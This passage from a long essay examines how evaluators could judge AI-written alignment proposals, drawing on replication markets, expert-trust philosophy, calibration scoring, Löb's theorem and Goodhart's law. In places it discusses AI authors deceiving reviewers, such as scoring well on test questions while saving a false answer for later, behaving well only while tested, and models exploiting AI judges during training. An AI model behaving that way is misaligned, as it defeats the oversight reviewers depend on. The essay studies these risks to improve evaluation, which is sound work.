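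In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) gave psychologists $100 each to trade contracts that paid $1 if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. A price of 70 cents therefore meant traders put the chance of replication at about 70 per cent. Market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 29 of 41 findings (71 per cent), counting any price above 50 cents as a prediction of success. The same people's answers to a survey before trading correctly predicted 23 of 40 (58 per cent). Giving more weight to those who rated themselves as more expert reduced that to 20 of 40.

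These results look less impressive beside the base rate. Only 16 of the 41 findings replicated, so someone who knew nothing about them could have been right 61 per cent of the time by always predicting failure. The market got four more findings right than that strategy, and the survey did no better than it. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) puts the success rate in social psychology at 25 per cent, so always predicting failure there would be right 75 per cent of the time. Evaluators who mostly see unsound alignment proposals could be even more accurate by rejecting everything, but they would never find a sound one.

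Larger samples support the view that forecasters have some ability to predict which findings will replicate. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four forecasting projects in *Predicting replicability*. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's social science programme* reports that the markets in those projects correctly predicted the outcomes for 76 of 104 findings (73 per cent) and the surveys for 68 of 103 (66 per cent).

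Laypeople probably did better than chance because psychology is about people. Even someone who has never run an experiment has a lifetime's experience of how people behave, and can notice implausible claims about them. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than themselves. The laypeople also lacked training rather than ability, and they improved when someone gave them an honest account of the evidence. We can therefore infer little from their results about a reviewer who can't follow the argument, or who depends on the author to explain how strong it is.

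### Rating conceptual arguments

The theory in the eighty-page proposal is conceptual research, for which there may be no result to predict. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) want to know how well AI systems can do such work, because much of the help people hope to get from AI on AI risk can't be checked by experiment. They ask about arguments instead of conclusions. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* explains that people can judge an argument in its context more easily than they can judge who is right.

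*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) collects statements of positions in fields such as AI safety, decision theory and philosophy of mind, along with critiques of each. Experts rated the critiques on criteria that include how central the disputed point is to the position, how successfully the critique attacks it, and whether the critique's claims are correct. A critique can therefore earn a high rating even if the position it attacks is true.

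Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a version with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. This measures agreement with the experts, so a model that shared all their mistakes would get a perfect score. It is also hard to tell from these numbers how much the experts agree with each other, because more than half of the critiques must have only one rating.

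*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that an AI judge agreed with experts more closely after being trained on the ratings. Most of the gain came from recognising low-quality critiques, many of them written by models. Cortes and Lawrence similarly found that reviewers are better at spotting poor papers than good ones. The judge kept its advantage on reworded critiques, so it wasn't relying only on style.

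AI judges can also give plausible scores while getting the order wrong. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared several AI judges with a panel of people who ranked research proposals on 20 questions. Some models gave scores close to the panel's average but agreed with its ranking less than individual reviewers did. They came closest to people on clarity and detail, and differed more on novelty and feasibility. A company therefore couldn't rely on such a judge to choose among proposals just because its scores resembled a human reviewer's.

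### What carries over to alignment

None of these studies measured how often experts are right about alignment proposals, and nobody else seems to have either. Even if experts were as accurate about them as they were in these studies, their judgments would be weak evidence. Suppose 5 per cent of proposals are sound, and a reviewer is right 60 per cent of the time about sound and unsound ones alike. The reviewer's approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so it raises the probability that a proposal is sound to about 7 per cent. At 73 per cent accuracy, which the pooled markets achieved, approval would raise it to about 12 per cent.

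More reviewers would help if their errors were independent. If five reviewers were each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be right 68 per cent of the time. But the majority vote of Wen's five experts was no more accurate than chance. Alignment researchers disagree about much of their field's conceptual work, and those in the same camp may share errors.

The company's five reviewers have one advantage over the people who rated untested ideas for Si and colleagues. They have seen experiments, and can ask about missing comparisons or badly chosen measures, as Si's later reviewers did. But those experiments were on small models, and the proposal is still untested on the system that the company will train in the spring.

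The company could at least measure how well its reviewers predict results that it can observe safely. Before testing the honesty method on a medium-sized model, it could ask each reviewer to write down the rate of false statements they expect. Testing every method this way would be expensive. Dreber and colleagues face the same problem with replications, and they suggest running markets on many studies and replicating a few at random, so that traders have a reason to be careful about all of them. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a project in which a market helped choose which studies to repeat. Across 26 of the project's findings, forecasters' average belief that a result would replicate had a correlation of 0.48 with whether it did.

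A reviewer who predicts results well on medium-sized models deserves more trust when predicting results on slightly larger ones. That track record is weaker evidence of how well the reviewer would judge a system that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and the company can't safely collect one on such systems.

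## Cues about the author

The company could keep the same kind of record on authors as on its reviewers. It could also look at how an author argues, who agrees with them and what they stand to gain. People choose doctors and mechanics this way without knowing much about medicine or engines. This approach is attractive for alignment because the reviewers wouldn't have to understand the theory.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when such judgements are reasonable. He imagines a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject that they trust, and can't become an expert before they have to decide. The company would be in much this position if a rival researcher warned it that the honesty method will fail on the stronger system. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help the novice choose:

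- the arguments each expert gives, including their replies to each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

### How the experts argue

A novice who could check an expert's premises, and see that they support the conclusion, wouldn't need to consider who the expert was. Goldman thinks a novice who can't do this may still learn something by watching the expert debate a rival. If the expert answers every objection the rival raises, and the rival never answers the expert's, the best explanation may be that the expert knows more. Goldman puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

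Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that even the full set of replies helps, because he expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert who isn't good at debating. An AI author makes this worse, since it can write a plausible answer to any objection in seconds, so an unsound proposal is almost as likely to have an answer as a sound one. Failing to answer is still informative, as when a proposal never states its main idea.

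### How many experts agree

If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Goldman makes this precise with likelihood ratios. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false).

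Suppose the honesty method has a 5 per cent chance of being sound, and X's endorsement, with a likelihood ratio of 4, raises it to 17 per cent. If Y would agree with X 80 per cent of the time whether X was right or wrong, Y's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 17 per cent. If Y would agree 90 per cent of the time when X is right and 60 per cent when X is wrong, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to 24 per cent. Y's agreement can still be evidence after Y has heard X's reasons, as long as Y has some chance of catching X's mistakes.

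Agreement among five copies of the same AI model is little more evidence than the opinion of one copy, because they have the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. Models from different companies may share errors too, since they learn from much of the same text.

Coady's *When experts disagree* objects that the principle behind the guru example isn't true in general, and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that people choose whom to follow, so if sensible people tend to follow reliable leaders, a large following is some evidence that the leader is reliable. This reason wouldn't apply to copies of a model, because they don't choose each other for their reliability.

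Levy's objection is more practical. Scientists have to rely on each other's work, and how much they should varies by field. Telling reasonable reliance from groupthink takes knowledge of the field, which the novice doesn't have.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. Credentials help filter out cranks, but Mochizuki had excellent ones. Levy points out that lasting disputes usually have well-qualified people on both sides. A novice who asks someone else to rate the experts must also decide whether to trust that person.

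An author's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may be because companies chose to study drugs they expected to do well, but a novice should still trust the company-funded studies less.

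An AI company that wants to release its next model has a similar interest in hearing that the honesty method works. Its critics may also have interests, such as winning grants or defending a position they took years ago. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, because then the other experts a novice might consult have it too. Someone who doubts alignment researchers because many work for AI companies can't remove that doubt by consulting more alignment researchers.

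### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past successes may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can recognise some of them because a claim that only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people could work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who keeps getting such claims right must know something, especially when there were many possible answers. The novice can then also place some trust in the people this expert trained or vouches for.

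Levy replies that visible success may not answer the question the novice cares about. Drivers can tell that their new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a model that behaves well after an author's training might have behaved well without it. AI developers can check this by training a second copy of the model without the author's method. But they can't use this comparison to test for harms that only a much stronger system would cause, which are the harms the company most needs to know about.

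Levy concludes that people use cues like Goldman's to extend trust they already have. They rely on credentials from institutions they trust, so whether they find good or bad experts depends on whether they trust the right institutions. His argument is most convincing for long public disputes like the one over climate change, which an easy cue would have settled years ago. The company's reviewers know more than his novices and can ask an author for new predictions, so they should be able to learn more from a track record than he allows.

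### Fields with no outside test

Some fields may have no successes that an outsider could recognise. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test of expertise that outsiders can use and no link to another field that has one. Particle physics isn't an island, because although outsiders can't judge it directly, nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. His most likely candidates are morality, aesthetics and perhaps philosophy.

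Alignment research on current models is linked to ordinary machine learning, where outsiders can see some of the results. Theories about systems that nobody has built have a much weaker link. Nguyen calls fields that are nearly cut off in this way "cognitive swamps". His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders could have checked in principle but found very hard to check in practice.

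The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral advice is useless, because only an expert can recognise a moral expert and an expert doesn't need the advice. Nguyen answers that most people who want advice are partial experts. For example, someone with generally good moral judgement may know that they often miss racial insensitivity. They can defer on that subject to a friend whose judgement they have found sound on other subjects. Similarly, reviewers who understand statistics but not the theory could trust an author on the theory if they have found the author's statistics careful, and if people who are good at statistics tend to be good at the theory too.

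But reviewers can rely on their own judgement to choose experts only if that judgement is mostly right. Suppose they wrongly believe that AI systems are very unlikely to deceive people. They will rate experts who share the belief more highly, ask those experts for advice, and become more confident in it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and he stresses that one can form without anybody being lazy or dishonest. In fields where non-experts can check the results, an obvious failure, such as a car that won't start, can break the circle, but a cognitive island has no such check.

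He also thinks that people who disagree deeply about a subject on an island can't settle the disagreement by appointing experts, because they will disagree about whom to appoint. This seems true of conceptual alignment research. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and someone who agrees with Christiano would probably choose different panels to judge the eighty-page proposal.

### The Client and the Expert

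A customer can also fail by not knowing what to ask an expert for. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) introduces this problem with the comedy sketch "The Expert", in which a client wants seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The Expert spends a minute explaining that nobody can draw this, and the client takes him to mean that it is possible in principle.

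Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI system to be the Client. They may misunderstand the system's output, or be unable to tell an expert from someone who sounds like one. They also may not notice that anything has gone wrong, and then they can't fix it by trial and error.

In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal activity and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them, and trusts the answer. But a prediction about text has no particular connection with whether the plan is good. Wentworth thinks many people would catch this mistake, and expects real mistakes to be subtler.

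He therefore predicts that the client's ignorance will be the main bottleneck, and that making the AI system a better expert will do little to fix that. Better interfaces could prevent some mistakes, but their designers would have to know which mistakes to prevent. He is more hopeful about educating the client, because even partial knowledge helps. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to question the model's answer.

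One commenter replied that this proves too much, since people successfully outsource mental work all the time and most office jobs consist of it. Another noted that a good chief executive doesn't need to be able to do all the specialised engineering. A third argued, much as Leike did, that people who can't judge an AI system's proposals can't judge human ones either.

Wentworth answered that people's expertise isn't fixed. People who can't outsource the work today may be able to outsource more of it after studying the subject. The third commenter then suggested that people might already be able to evaluate proposed verification methods, and could outsource the search for them. Wentworth compared this to the Client hiring someone to devise a method for verifying lines when she needs to pick up a pen and draw some.

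A later reviewer of his post defends outsourcing with the common argument that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer thinks cautious developers might benefit from AI research if they moved one step at a time, but also wants strong protection against superhuman deception, and nobody yet knows how to build that protection.

The commenters are right that ignorant clients often get good work. In most office jobs, though, the client eventually notices a bad result, and Wentworth is worried about bad results that the client doesn't notice. He predicts that ignorance will be the main bottleneck, but he doesn't compare it with other obstacles, such as a dishonest expert. His remedy also suits clients who lack knowledge better than clients who lack ability.

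### Recognising someone better than oneself

Psychologists have tested whether people who are bad at something can tell who is good at it. Justin Kruger and David Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) is famous for finding that students in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic put themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, when they had scored at the 12th. The paper also covers how well students judge others. Several weeks after a grammar test, students from the top and bottom quarters graded five other students' answers. The top group's grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom group. Seeing the other students' answers didn't lead the bottom group to rate themselves lower.

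In later work, Dunning and Jeremy Cone argued that people find it harder to recognise the best performers than the worst. They called this the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet whom nobody believed. Suppose a grader marks ten true-or-false questions using her own answers, seven of which are right. A student who gets everything right will receive 7 out of 10, because the grader will mark three correct answers as errors. A student who gets everything wrong will receive 3. She can tell that the first did better than the second, but she will give 10 to a student who makes the same three mistakes as she does.

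Critics have argued that the Dunning-Kruger effect is largely a statistical artefact. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, students at the 12th would overrate themselves by 53 points and students at the 88th would underrate themselves by 23. This would closely resemble the published pattern, even if poor students were no worse than good ones at judging themselves. A 2020 study of intelligence in 929 people by Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski used methods meant to avoid the artefact and found little sign of the effect.

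The criticism doesn't apply to the grading result, which compares students' grades for other people with those people's true scores. But that result comes from only 36 students, on a task where grading an answer takes nearly the same knowledge as giving it. A weaker judge should do better on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

Nguyen discusses the same limit on a cognitive island. People who rate others by how often they agree with them could never find anyone better than themselves. He suggests looking at how the agreement came about. For example, a student who notices that her adviser keeps raising arguments she hadn't thought of, and that she usually changes her mind after considering them, has reason to think the adviser is the better judge. A reviewer could keep count of such cases with an AI author, but the count would also rise if the author were merely persuasive.

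### Questions whose answers are known

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by testing an author on questions whose answers the evaluators already know. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this that risk analysts use for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. Each expert answers "seed" questions from their field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Each question asks about a quantity, and the expert gives three values that they think it has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below.

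If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about 1 true answer should fall below their low value, 9 between their low and middle values, 9 between their middle and high values, and 1 above their high value. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored did. A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be calibrated by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

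Suppose the company tests three authors in this way, with a cut-off of 0.05:

| | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 75% |
| Author B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.0009 | 2.0 | 0% |
| Author C | 0 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 25% |

Author B gives the narrowest ranges, but 9 of the 20 true values fall outside them. The company then asks for the probability that the honesty method will keep false statements below 5 per cent on a medium-sized model. A answers 80 per cent, B 5 per cent and C 40 per cent. The simple average is 42 per cent, and the average using Cooke's weights is 70 per cent.

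The company can use the test without understanding how the authors reach their answers. In past applications, most experts have failed it through overconfidence. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that researchers often judged the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. When Abigail Colson and Cooke later set the weights on some questions and judged them on others, the weights still beat simple averages in most studies.

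Success on seed questions may not carry over to the question the company cares about. Seed questions must have known answers, so they will mostly concern current models. An author may be excellent at predicting the results of experiments on those models but poor at reasoning about what the results imply for a stronger system. An AI author may also have seen the answers during training, unless the company uses unpublished results.

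An author who wanted to mislead the company would have good reason to answer the seed questions well and save the false answer for later. If honest and dishonest authors are equally capable, they are equally likely to score well, so a good score is no evidence of honesty (its likelihood ratio is 1).

Even an honest author's record supports only modest confidence. An author who is wrong 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly. By the same calculation, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with similar confidence takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

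### Adopting an author's opinions

If the company trusts an author's judgement, it still has to decide how far to replace its own opinions with the author's. Philosophers have a formal rule for complete deference. For any claim H and any number x,

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x.

If a company followed this rule and learned that an AI author was 90 per cent confident that the honesty method is sound, the company would become 90 per cent confident too.

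Dorst and colleagues, in *Deference Done Better* (2021), discuss how this rule fails when experts are unsure of their own opinions. Someone who learns that the expert's probabilities are exactly those on a certain list becomes certain of that fact, and under the rule the expert must then be certain of it too. So nobody can consistently follow the rule for an expert who has any doubt about their own probabilities, and most people couldn't say whether they are 80 or 82 per cent confident of something.

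They propose a weaker condition called total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the evaluator's own expected value. If X is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, the condition becomes simpler. On learning that the expert is at least 90 per cent confident in the claim, the evaluator should be at least 90 per cent confident too. When experts are certain of their own opinions, total trust is equivalent to the original rule.

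Dorst and colleagues prove that totally trusting an expert is equivalent to preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities rather than one's own. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own, on any reasonable measure. These decisions still use the evaluator's values, so a company could have good reason to use an AI author's probabilities when deciding whether to deploy a system, but no reason to let the author make the decision.

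To adopt either rule, an evaluator needs to know three things about the expert. The expert's confidence must match how often they are right on this kind of question, which their record on other kinds may not show. They must report the confidence they actually have. They must also have taken account of whatever the evaluator knows. If a reviewer has found a bug in the honesty experiments that the author doesn't know about, the reviewer shouldn't adopt the author's 90 per cent.

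Total trust is easier to satisfy than the original rule when the expert is unsure of their own opinions, but the evaluator still faces all of this. Total trust also has to hold for every quantity a decision might depend on. Seed questions can show that it fails, but can confirm it only for quantities similar to those the evaluator has tested.

### Approving a successor without predicting it

Deference rules assume that the evaluator can ask an expert for opinions, so they don't cover an AI system that makes thousands of choices without consulting anyone. A designer who could predict all of those choices would have to be about as capable as the system. Vinge's principle therefore holds that an agent that builds a smarter one must usually approve its design without knowing exactly what it will choose. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of imagining minds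 greater than one's own.

Chess programs show that it can be reasonable to approve a proposal because of what is known about its author. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. They still had good reason to think it would play to win, because they had written that goal into the program and could watch it play as many games as they liked. But the developers of a modern AI system train its goals rather than writing them, and they can't safely test how it behaves when the stakes are highest.

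Benja Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), study the problem in a simplified form, with an agent that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. The agent uses a formal proof system T and wants to build a successor that uses T as well. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
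3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The argument doesn't require the agent to predict what the successor will do, but the agent has to prove the second step in T, and Martin Löb's 1955 theorem prevents this. According to the theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it also proves φ. The agent can therefore prove the second step for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to check the successor's choices one by one, which it was trying to avoid.

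The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Mathematicians can construct such a sentence in any proof system T that can handle basic arithmetic. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". The following argument then works within T. If T proves L, T also proves that it proves L. Combined with the meaning of L, this implies that T proves φ, and so, by the supposition, φ is true. This argument proves "if T proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L, so T proves L and therefore φ. If φ is "0 = 1", it follows that a T that proved "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ would prove a falsehood.

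The agent can get around the theorem by building a successor with a weaker proof system. For example, it can add to T the assumption that everything T proves is true, and use this stronger system to approve a successor that uses T. But any successor that one builds this way must use a system weaker than T. An agent that starts with 100 such assumptions can approve a chain of at most 100 successors, each able to prove less than the one before. Fallenstein and Soares describe several attempts to avoid this loss, none of which fully solves the problem.

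Probabilities make the obstacle less severe. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own later judgement. If it assumes that its later probability for a statement will be above 90 per cent, its present probability for that statement is about 90 per cent or more. This is close to total trust in a future self. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and it concerns beliefs about mathematics, not whether a successor's actions will be good.

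In the plan where each AI system helps to align the next, Löb's theorem rules out the argument that a system can prove its successor safe because both reason in the same way. The theorem doesn't stop the company's reviewers or current AI systems from trusting a successor, because neither works from a fixed set of axioms. But an AI system that assesses its successor will need other evidence, and for now most of that comes from experiments on systems weaker than the one it has to approve.

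## Why cues weaken when authors are selected for approval

A cue that separates sound proposals from unsound ones may stop doing so once authors benefit from proposals that have it. Selection pressure is any process that favours proposals because evaluators approve of them, such as redrafting a paper until a journal accepts it or training an AI system on reviewers' verdicts. This pressure can weaken cues even when no author means to deceive.

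### Redrafting until something passes

Suppose an AI system has 1,000 ideas for alignment methods, of which 100 are sound, and writes each one up once. Evaluators approve 90 per cent of the drafts of sound ideas and 10 per cent of the rest. They therefore approve 90 sound ideas and 90 unsound ones, so only half of the approved ideas are sound.

Now suppose the system can redraft any idea that the review rejects, up to a limit of 20 drafts, and the reviewers judge each draft afresh. Almost every sound idea passes sooner or later. An unsound idea fails all 20 times with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the other 88 per cent pass as well:

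| Drafts allowed | Sound ideas that pass | Unsound ideas that pass | Share of passes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 99 | 171 | 37% |
| 5 | 100 | 369 | 21% |
| 10 | 100 | 586 | 15% |
| 20 | 100 | 791 | 11% |

The reviewers judge each draft as accurately as before, but their approval is now nearly worthless, because the share of approved ideas that are sound is close to the 10 per cent that were sound to begin with. To get that share back to half with 20 drafts allowed, they would have to pass only about 0.6 per cent of unsound drafts instead of 10 per cent.

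A company can judge an idea better if it can see the rejected drafts. Passing on the first draft has a likelihood ratio of 9. Passing on the second has a ratio of 1, because a sound idea fails and then passes with probability 0.1 × 0.9, and an unsound one with probability 0.9 × 0.1. Passing on the third has a ratio of 1/9, so it counts against the idea. But a model trained on reviewers' verdicts has in effect done its redrafting before it submits anything, so the first draft the company sees may come after thousands of rejected attempts during training.

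The calculation assumes that each verdict is independent of the last, which makes redrafting look more effective than it often is. If reviewers reject an unsound idea because of a flaw that every draft shares, they will reject all 20 drafts. If all their rejections of unsound ideas were like this, about half of what passed would still be sound. But real reviews also involve some luck. When one NeurIPS committee rejected a paper, the other still had a 15 per cent chance of accepting it. An author who learns from each rejection will also do better than one who just tries again. The sound share of what passes could even fall below 10 per cent if unsound ideas are easier to make convincing than sound ones.

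### Counting convincing proposals

Wentworth argues more generally that convincing documents vastly outnumber those that are also correct. Another commenter in the 2022 discussion of Leike's plan illustrated this with invented numbers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts that are 10,000 bits long, or around 200 words of ordinary English. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ are coherent, 2²⁰⁰ look to a human reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ both look promising and are correct. An author who picked a promising-looking text at random would have about one chance in 10³⁰ of picking a correct one.

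Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so narrowing the 2²⁰⁰ promising texts to the 2¹⁰⁰ correct ones takes another 100 bits. Selecting harder for a promising appearance can't supply those bits, because all 2²⁰⁰ texts already look promising. A longer review supplies some of them. The commenter guessed that 2²⁵⁰ texts would survive a day of review by Christiano, 2²⁰⁰ would survive a month, and 2¹⁵⁰ would survive five years. By that estimate, only about one in 10¹⁵ of the texts that survived five years would be correct.

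Christiano replied that the argument applies just as well to people. If it were right, almost everything people wrote that looked like good alignment work would be persuasive but wrong, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". He suggested that evaluators would get better estimates by imagining they had delegated the work to sociopaths, or to people whose strengths differed slightly from their own.

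Wentworth answered that people have more to go on than the finished text. Someone writing a proposal can observe their own reasoning and trust the process that produced it. They can also show that reasoning to others, and a whole train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. Wentworth expected this to help much less with an AI system. Its real reasoning may be so unlike a person's that it could more easily write a human-looking explanation than reason in the way the explanation describes.

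The commenter who supplied the numbers took a similar view of human authors, arguing that truth-seeking researchers reach only a tiny part of the 2²⁰⁰ promising texts and that most of that part is correct. Someone else pointed out that a model trained only to imitate existing researchers would be under no more pressure to please reviewers than those researchers are.

These replies show that the counting argument depends on assuming that the author is equally likely to write any promising text. No real author works like that, so the ratio of 2²⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰ is weak evidence of how often real proposals are sound. But the argument is right that the missing information needs a source. If the reviewers can't supply it, it has to come from the author's knowledge and from whatever makes the author use that knowledge honestly.

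Christiano also replies that long, well-informed review makes good work easier than deception. This reply is about effort, which the counts leave out. Suppose an author could write a sound paper in 500 hours, or an unsound one that passes a short review in 50. If informed critics find ten holes in the unsound paper, and each takes another 60 hours to cover up, the unsound paper takes 650 hours and the author is better off doing honest work. If they find only five, it takes 350 hours and is still easier than the sound paper. The reply also assumes the author can write a sound proposal. If the author can't, however long they work, tougher reviews will produce either no proposals or more convincing unsound ones.

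### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which Wentworth illustrated with the Soviet nail factory, can work in a mild or a severe way.

The mild form of weakening occurs because the winner of any contest was probably lucky. Suppose proposals differ in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and reviewers' scores contain random errors with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 1,000 proposals will score about 46 points above average but be only about 23 points better. The best-scoring of a million will score about 69 points above average and be about 34 points better. The gap between score and quality grows, but selecting from more proposals still produces a better winner.

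Selecting for high scores eventually lowers quality when a few proposals get scores unrelated to their merits. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is worthless but gets top marks from the reviewers. An author who picks the best-scoring of 100 drafts has a 1 per cent chance of having such a draft among them. An author who picks from 100,000 will almost certainly find one and submit it. So as the number of drafts grows, quality first rises and later collapses, while the score goes up throughout.

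In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models. They couldn't pay people to rate everything, so they treated the scores of one fixed AI judge, the "gold" judge, as the truth. They trained other judges to imitate it, then optimised a model to score well with the imitations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that true quality at first grew with the square root of the distance the model had moved from its starting point, then stalled or declined past a certain distance.

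Aouad and colleagues asked how much the judge's own training limits the gain. In their mathematical model, the improvement in true quality can be no more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, and K measures how far optimisation moves the author from its starting point. M is the number of comparisons between answers that the judge has learned from, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The term with M appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and nobody has any information about the rest. At best, the author can find the best of the relevant answers among those 2M. For normally distributed quality, the best of n answers is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean.

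Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), more optimisation can't raise the ceiling, and more data raises it very slowly. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

The test of this prediction used small judges trained on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger one. For each of 128 questions, each small judge chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true quality of the chosen answers grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted, and the fitted curves explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. The pattern held even when about a third of the comparisons were wrong.

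This result is a more careful version of the point about missing bits, but it shares the counting argument's weakness. It measures improvement over an author whose initial choices are unrelated to quality, while an author who already knows a lot about alignment starts from a higher level. The model's comparisons are also fixed in advance, whereas a reviewer can ask new questions about a suspicious proposal.

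### Better judges last longer

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how an evaluator's ability affects this decline. It compares small AI judges that reason before giving a verdict with equally small ones that don't, using a much larger model as the gold judge. Models trained with either kind of small judge eventually got very high scores from that judge. When the small judges didn't reason, the gold judge's scores dropped to a very low point. When they did, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell less, but still fell as training went on.

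This partly supports Christiano's view that better evaluation helps long before it is perfect. But the judge's scores never showed when quality had peaked. The experimenters could see the peak because they had a better judge. The company has no better judge of the honesty proposal than its five reviewers, so it wouldn't know when to stop.

An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary work may also be a poor predictor of their accuracy on work selected for their approval. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests AI judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, partly on creative writing. It finds a gap between how well a judge rates a fixed set of answers and how well it works as a training signal. Judges that gave only an answer usually led to better models than judges that reasoned first, which is hard to reconcile with the previous study's result. The two studies may disagree because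 they used different training methods. Either way, the prediction tests that the company could give its reviewers would measure their accuracy on proposals that nobody had yet selected to please them.

In some cases, quality never improves. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose training rewarded surface features of legal writing. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the average reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true score stayed near zero. The experimenters chose a bad measure on purpose, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't indicate how often it does.

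The errors that get past reviewers may look unremarkable. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models in training easily learned to exploit AI judges of school mathematics problems, and that the answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions. Reviewers therefore can't protect themselves just by watching for strange or elaborate proposals.

The harm from Goodhart's law can also grow as the author becomes more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, an AI system pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong goal causes a catastrophe once it is capable enough. Under the same conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe, and a system with the right limits on its capabilities produces valuable results. Their theorem is about systems acting in the world, but an author that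 is only moderately good at pleasing reviewers may likewise be more useful than one that is extremely good at it.

### Training on human approval

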